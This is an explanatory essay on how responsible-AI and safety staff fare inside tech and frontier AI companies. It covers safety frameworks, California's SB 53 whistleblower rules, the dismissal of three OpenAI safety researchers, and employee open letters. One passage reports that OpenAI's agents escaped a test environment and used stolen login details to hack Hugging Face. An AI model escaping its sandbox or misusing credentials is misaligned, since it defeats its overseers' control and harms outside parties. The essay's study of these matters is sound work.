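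This pattern is older than AI. Deng and colleagues cite Edelman's research on how American companies built up their human resources departments in response to antidiscrimination law. When a law is vague, companies can respond by setting up procedures, which courts may accept as evidence of diligence even if the underlying practices stay the same. Waldman later described a similar pattern in privacy.

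However, Bamberger and Mulligan, whose work on corporate privacy Rakova and colleagues discuss, found that vague rules could make companies rely more on their privacy professionals' judgment, which gave those professionals autonomy and power. A detailed rulebook might have reduced their work to checking items off a list. The two accounts are compatible, since a vague law gives a company a reason to appoint someone but doesn't determine whether that person can change a product. Deng and colleagues suggest that regulators should ask companies to justify their trade-offs and show how they acted on the risks they found. Pellworth could easily prove to a regulator that it had held a review, but it would have more trouble explaining what it did about the 11-point gap.

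Regulation can change company practice before it takes effect. Many of the studies in Deng and colleagues' review indicate that the prospect of scrutiny leads companies to write internal policies, create roles and set aside money. Practitioners use this prospect to argue that responsible AI work is a condition of selling in a regulated market, and the argument works especially well where a legal department already has leaders' attention. But this leverage lasts only while people expect the law, so a practitioner should use that time to secure changes that are hard to reverse, such as commitments in customer contracts.

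### What happened to Twitter's ethics team

Rumman Chowdhury, who co-wrote *Where Responsible AI Meets Reality*, later led Twitter's Machine Learning, Ethics, Transparency and Accountability team, or META (unrelated to the company Meta). Twitter formed the team in 2021, with paid staff, to audit its algorithms for bias and other unintended harms. Gizmodo (2022) reported that Twitter stopped using an automatic image-cropping algorithm after the team's researchers found evidence of racial bias.

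Elon Musk completed his purchase of Twitter in late October 2022, and the company began mass layoffs on the evening of 3 November. Ortutay and O'Brien (2022) reported in *Elon Musk defends Twitter layoffs* that, according to laid-off employees, Twitter had eliminated the team that checked its algorithms for bias. A member of the team wrote that the company had let go everyone on it "minus one". Business Insider reported that the remaining member quit later that month.

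Twitter cut about half of its 7,500 employees and nearly all of this team. Musk said he had no choice because the company was losing more than $4 million a day. Bove writes that the team knew Musk intended to eliminate it and hurried to publish months of research before he took over. The published work remained available after the layoffs.

An outside legal obligation lasted longer. Months before the takeover, Twitter had settled a case with the Federal Trade Commission, the US consumer protection agency, over targeting ads with phone numbers and email addresses that users had supplied to secure their accounts. Twitter paid $150 million and accepted independent audits and monitoring until 2042.

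When Musk later told security staff to give some journalists unrestricted access to Twitter's systems, two senior security officials said they declined to give one journalist direct access, which could have violated the order. According to BNN Bloomberg (2024), they created a safer way for the journalists to work without seeing user information. The order concerned privacy, not AI, but it gave employees a reason to refuse the company's owner that didn't depend on his goodwill. Musk can't end the order on his own authority, as he could the META team. In June 2026, Ars Technica reported that he was still trying to get out of it (*Elon Musk tries again to escape FTC audits of X data handling*).

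## What carries over to safety staff at frontier AI companies

Frontier AI companies, such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, develop the most capable general-purpose AI models. Their safety staff try to reduce severe risks from those models, such as a model helping someone build a biological weapon or acting outside its developer's control.

Applying the 2019 interviews to safety staff at frontier AI companies is an inference. Rakova and colleagues excluded people in purely research roles, which many safety staff hold, and their interviewees dealt largely with fairness and accountability. The companies have also changed a great deal since then. Even the much larger review by Deng and colleagues covers only studies published by August 2025, so it doesn't cover how safety staff fared in the events of 2026.

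### Similar pressures, but a stronger position

The pressure to launch is at least as strong. More than 1,100 employees of frontier companies wrote in the open letter *Pacing the Frontier* (2026) that each company is under "intense competitive pressure not to unilaterally slow". Responsible AI practitioners who wanted a two-week delay had to argue with a product manager about the launch date, and a safety researcher may also have to explain why a rival won't use those two weeks to get ahead.

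Success is harder for safety teams to measure. Pellworth's reviewers could at least compare refusal rates between age groups, but a team that prevents a catastrophe has no visible result to show, and its critics can argue that nothing would have happened anyway.

Safety staff also depend on leaders to keep their promises. OpenAI publicly promised 20% of its computing power to its "superalignment" team, which worked on controlling AI systems more capable than people. According to 80,000 Hours' career guide *Should you work at a frontier AI company?* (2023, last substantially updated August 2024), the team reportedly didn't get access to that computing power. Several senior members left in spring 2024, citing a lack of support, and OpenAI then dissolved the team.

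In other ways safety staff are better off than many of the people Rakova and colleagues interviewed. Frontier companies pay people to do safety work, and skilled AI researchers are hard to replace. In Brookings' *Researchers United?*, a venture capitalist who invests in AI argues that losing staff can be fatal to an AI company, because so few people can improve on the best models. Standout researchers were earning $5 million or more a year. But that argument is about AI researchers in general, and a company may worry less about losing safety staff than about losing the people who train its models.

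Employees don't always use this power for safety, either. In autumn 2023 OpenAI's board fired the chief executive, Sam Altman, for allegedly being dishonest. Employees threatened to leave, Altman returned, and he then replaced the board. So the best-known use of employee power at a frontier company removed the people who had tried to hold its leader to account. The power may also be temporary, because researchers won't be scarce if AI can do their jobs. *Pacing the Frontier* says the leading companies believe they could be close to automating AI research.

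Secrecy rules out some tactics that helped in 2019. A practitioner could send colleagues screenshots of an algorithm's bad outputs, but a safety researcher's best evidence may concern an unreleased model that few colleagues are allowed to discuss. Some of the harms could also be irreversible, so waiting for a public failure to cite in meetings would be a mistake.

### What safety frameworks commit companies to

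Safety staff also have a published policy on the risks they work on, which most practitioners lacked in 2019. This policy, called a safety framework, describes how a company will identify severe risks, test for them and respond. Twelve companies published one after a 2024 summit in Seoul, and SB 53, a California law on frontier AI, now requires large developers to do so.

Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, scored twelve frameworks against 65 criteria. Anthropic's scored highest, at 34%, and the median was 18%. The scores cover what companies wrote, which may differ from what they do. The criteria are demanding because they come from industries such as aviation and nuclear power, which have had decades to develop their practices.

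The table puts Rakova and colleagues' four questions to the twelve frameworks.

| Question | What the frameworks add | What was weak in late 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| When and how do we act? | Companies set thresholds for dangerous capabilities in advance | Most scored near zero on looking for risks that nobody has identified yet |
| How do we measure success? | Tests of whether a model has reached a threshold | Many thresholds relied on words such as "severe" or "acceptable", with no way to measure them |
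| What internal structures do we rely on? | A written account of who manages risk | Eight of the twelve mentioned no executive risk officer, and seven gave internal auditors no role |
| How do we resolve tensions? | Provisions for pausing development or release | Companies often only "may consider" a pause, and it was unclear who had the final say |

Setting thresholds in advance makes these companies look anticipatory, which is real progress because no interviewee in 2019 had seen anticipatory practice. Anthropic did best on structures because it was the only company to describe a position like an executive risk officer in detail.

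Like Pellworth's old review, most of the others left it unclear who could overrule whom. This is one of the easier faults to correct, because companies can name the person who can stop a release without the new science they may need to measure some of these risks. A framework that combined the best commitments of all twelve companies would score 75% on governance, against a median of 20%.

OpenAI has an unusual rule for resolving tensions. When its directors decide on safety and security, they must consider only the company's mission, not stockholders' financial interests. The rule is one of 20 concessions that the attorneys general of California and Delaware secured before OpenAI could restructure, and the campaign group Not For Private Gain (2026) considers it the most important. Like Twitter's privacy order, it doesn't depend on one executive's goodwill. But it applies to directors, who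 probably never hear about most of the compromises staff make before a release.

Companies revise these documents, so anyone using the four questions should read the current version and compare it with the previous one. Stelling and colleagues found that some revisions weakened commitments without a clear justification.

### Whom can safety staff tell?

A framework is useful only if someone can report the company for breaking it. SB 53 allows fines of up to $1 million for each violation of a company's own framework, although Stelling and colleagues caution that what counts as a violation is legally unclear.

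The law, as signed in September 2025, also protects employees who report problems if their job is to assess, manage or address the risk of critical safety incidents. They must have reasonable cause to believe that the company has violated the law or that its activities pose a specific and substantial danger to the public because of a catastrophic risk. A catastrophic risk means, roughly, that a model could contribute to a single incident that kills or seriously injures more than 50 people or does more than $1 billion of damage.

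Protection also depends on who receives the report. The law covers reports to the state attorney general, federal authorities, a manager, or a colleague in a similar role who can investigate or correct the problem. Large developers must also provide an anonymous internal channel and send monthly updates to anyone who uses it.

Journalists and outside evaluators aren't on that list. These provisions also don't cover an engineer outside the safety teams, or a safety researcher who thinks a test was rushed but can't connect it to a catastrophe or a violation. Most of the fairness problems the 2019 interviewees worked on wouldn't meet the threshold either. Other whistleblower laws may apply in these cases, so it's worth talking to a lawyer before reporting anything outside the company.

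Legal protection also has limits. A company that can't dismiss a whistleblower might still keep them away from sensitive research, and the reason would be hard to prove.

### OpenAI's dismissal of three safety researchers

In July 2026 OpenAI revealed that a large group of its AI agents had escaped a test environment and used stolen login details to hack Hugging Face, a site where developers share AI models. Stelling and colleagues had found that loss of control was among the risks for which companies' plans were least developed.

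OpenAI asked METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, to investigate. Two METR employees and a contractor worked at OpenAI's offices over a total of six days. In METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), the investigators said OpenAI had redacted nothing important to their conclusions, apart from the exceptions they noted.

About a month later, OpenAI dismissed safety staff members Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni. Korbak had been METR's technical contact for the investigation, and Balesni had also worked on it.

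OpenAI said an investigation had found that the three safety researchers it fired "violated clear policies on handling sensitive information". *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (ABC News, 2026) reports that the company said the firings "were not about safety concerns or speaking out" but wasn't more specific. *Controversy swirls at OpenAI over 'abrupt' firing of safety team members* (Forlini, 2026) reports that OpenAI alleged a pattern of misconduct and didn't link the dismissals to METR or the Hugging Face incident.

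The three researchers dispute this, and each has a different story:

- Korbak said OpenAI told him, verbally and not in writing, that the reason was how he had communicated with METR. He replied that talking to METR was his job.
- Jasmine Wang said OpenAI's reason was that she had accessed an executive's email. She had received access for recruiting and asked the IT department to remove it, but it didn't. She said she opened a sensitive email by accident and told the executive within minutes.
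- Balesni had been working with other companies on keeping AI models' reasoning open to monitoring. He said senior people knew about this work and that he removed sensitive details before sharing anything. He believes OpenAI fired the three for putting safety ahead of its near-term interests.

In their open letter, *OpenAI cannot make AI safe on its own*, Korbak, Wang and Balesni said that they had acted within the company's norms, and that OpenAI was still writing its policies for the Hugging Face investigation while the investigation was going on. They also denied leaking a story about OpenAI's models to the press.

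The public evidence can't show who is right. OpenAI hasn't published the details of the alleged violations, and the researchers have an obvious interest in defending their conduct. The three cases may have different explanations, since Jasmine Wang's involves an email account and not METR. The researchers fear that the dismissals have made former colleagues afraid to speak, but they give no evidence of how many feel that way.

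OpenAI says its policies were clear, while a person whose job included talking to an outside evaluator says he tried to follow rules that were still changing. Whichever account is true, anyone in that job needs written rules on what they may share, with whom, and who must approve it. Korbak and colleagues asked OpenAI for much the same thing, along with a promise not to use their dismissal as a pretext to limit auditors' access.

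Evaluators have few rights of their own, so they depend on people in this position. In *Frontier AI Auditing*, Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026) explain that companies usually grant access to confidential information through individual contracts, whose terms the public rarely sees. The company can substantially influence when an assessment takes place, what it covers and what the evaluator publishes. Brundage and colleagues want auditors to have secure access to company records and staff interviews under standard terms. Several members of the group work for organizations, including METR, that evaluate AI companies, so they have a stake in the proposal. But it would also protect employees, because a researcher who answers an auditor's questions under a standard procedure takes less personal risk than one who has to judge each message alone.

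### An open letter from more than 1,100 employees

The letter *Pacing the Frontier* is an example of the group action that Meyerson recommended, but on a much larger scale. It appeared on 28 July 2026 with 1,134 signatories (SiliconANGLE, *AI researchers call for new tools that can slow automated model development*, 2026), and a day later it had more than 1,200 (Nolan, *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*, 2026). Korbak and colleagues report 394 signatories from OpenAI.

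They asked the US government to support an international effort to develop the technical and governance tools needed to control the pace of automated AI research. They didn't ask their employers to slow down, or even say that a slowdown was needed yet.

Leaders as well as staff signed the letter, including Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, and OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki. The blogger thezvi reports in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter* that both companies endorsed it within about a day. Signing a letter takes less courage when your chief executive has signed it too, and it's harder to tell whether the signatures influenced anyone.

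Hundreds of Google and OpenAI employees asked for a larger concession in another open letter, which urged limits on military AI. At the time, their employers were reportedly negotiating the kind of arrangement they opposed. TechRadar's *Hundreds of Google and OpenAI employees sign open letter* quotes the signatories as saying that the government's strategy of dividing companies "only works if none of us know where the others stand". Similarly, John Schulman, chief scientist at Thinking Machines, said he signed *Pacing the Frontier* partly because it helped create common knowledge that companies might need to coordinate.

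In September Amodei published an essay urging companies to slow frontier development. White reported in *AI leaders support call to slow pace of frontier development* that major developers backed the call, but policymakers' reactions were mixed. In November, Amodei's *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026) set out principles for legislation and listed steps that Anthropic had taken voluntarily.

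The letter may have contributed to this, but the order of events doesn't prove it. Amodei signed the letter on the first day, so he evidently agreed with it before it had any effect. The Hugging Face incident also became public that month and gave every company another reason to worry. Better evidence of the letter's influence would be a company that delayed a model, or a government that funded the tools, and named the letter as a reason.

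### Is influence a good reason to join?

Some people who think AI could cause human extinction advise engineers never to work at a frontier company, even on safety. They argue, among other things, that a new employee has too little influence to justify taking the job. To change the company's direction, the employee would have to reach a senior position without adopting their colleagues' views, then push against the company's financial interests and survive the backlash. People who already have influence tend to use it sparingly so they can keep it.

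The same critics doubt that an insider could sound the alarm. Companies are likely to restrict the most important information to senior staff. A whistleblower also usually gets only one chance, and if the danger grows gradually, there may never be an obvious time to use it.

80,000 Hours is more favorable to joining. It considers some inside roles, such as safety research, information security, and writing model release policies, among the best ways to reduce the risk. People in these roles can work with stronger models, more computing power and better-informed colleagues than they would find outside. But it advises that wanting to influence a company's culture or decisions probably shouldn't be a big reason to take a job there.

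So the two sides disagree more about the work itself than about influence. The critics think most safety research inside these companies helps them build more powerful models sooner, or gives them an excuse to. 80,000 Hours thinks much of it still reduces risk overall, and evidence about influence can't settle which view is right.

The critics are mostly right that individual newcomers have little influence. OpenAI dissolved its superalignment team even though the team had senior members and a public promise from the company. The Brookings article argues that AI researchers have unusual power, but it concedes that perhaps no employee can stop a release alone.

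But insiders sometimes matter a lot when they write something that other people adopt. Anthropic published a safety framework in 2023, and 80,000 Hours thinks it influenced OpenAI and Google DeepMind to create their own. Outside pressure can help too. Until May 2024, OpenAI used financial incentives to get departing employees to sign agreements not to criticize it, and stopped only after a public outcry.

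The public record probably understates insiders' influence, because resignations and dismissals make the news, while an engineer who quietly persuades a team to repeat a test usually doesn't. Still, a newcomer can't count on successes that nobody can see. Someone deciding whether to join should ask whether the job would be worth doing if they never changed a decision outside their own team.

### Questions for safety staff

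Safety staff can ask for the name of the person who can stop a release, and when that person last did so. If nobody can remember a delay, they can ask what test result would cause one. The answer should match the company's current framework. Safety staff should also know how to reach that person without going through the manager responsible for the launch.

It helps to know whether the person who reviews your performance has a bonus that depends on a release date. If so, you could ask for someone outside the product group to decide your pay and promotion. It also helps to agree in advance that a well-run test counts as good work even when the result is inconvenient.

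Safety staff should get written rules on what they may tell outsiders before they speak to an evaluator, a researcher at another company or a friend who works on safety. The rules should cover draft results and informal conversations as well as finished reports. Staff should keep a record of approvals where company policy allows it, and ask for new ones when an incident changes their job. They should go over any exit agreement with a lawyer before signing it.

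**What would show that you have no influence?** Decide this early, because it's easy to keep finding reasons to stay. 80,000 Hours recommends keeping friends and savings outside the company so that you can afford to leave. You might choose a date a year from now and treat these as warning signs:

- No model has changed, and no release has moved, because of anything your team found.
- You usually hear about important decisions after someone has made them.
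- Leaders have promised staff or computing power more than once, and it hasn't arrived.
- Your manager has moved you towards work that mainly makes the models more capable.
- You have started leaving out findings that you expect people to dislike.
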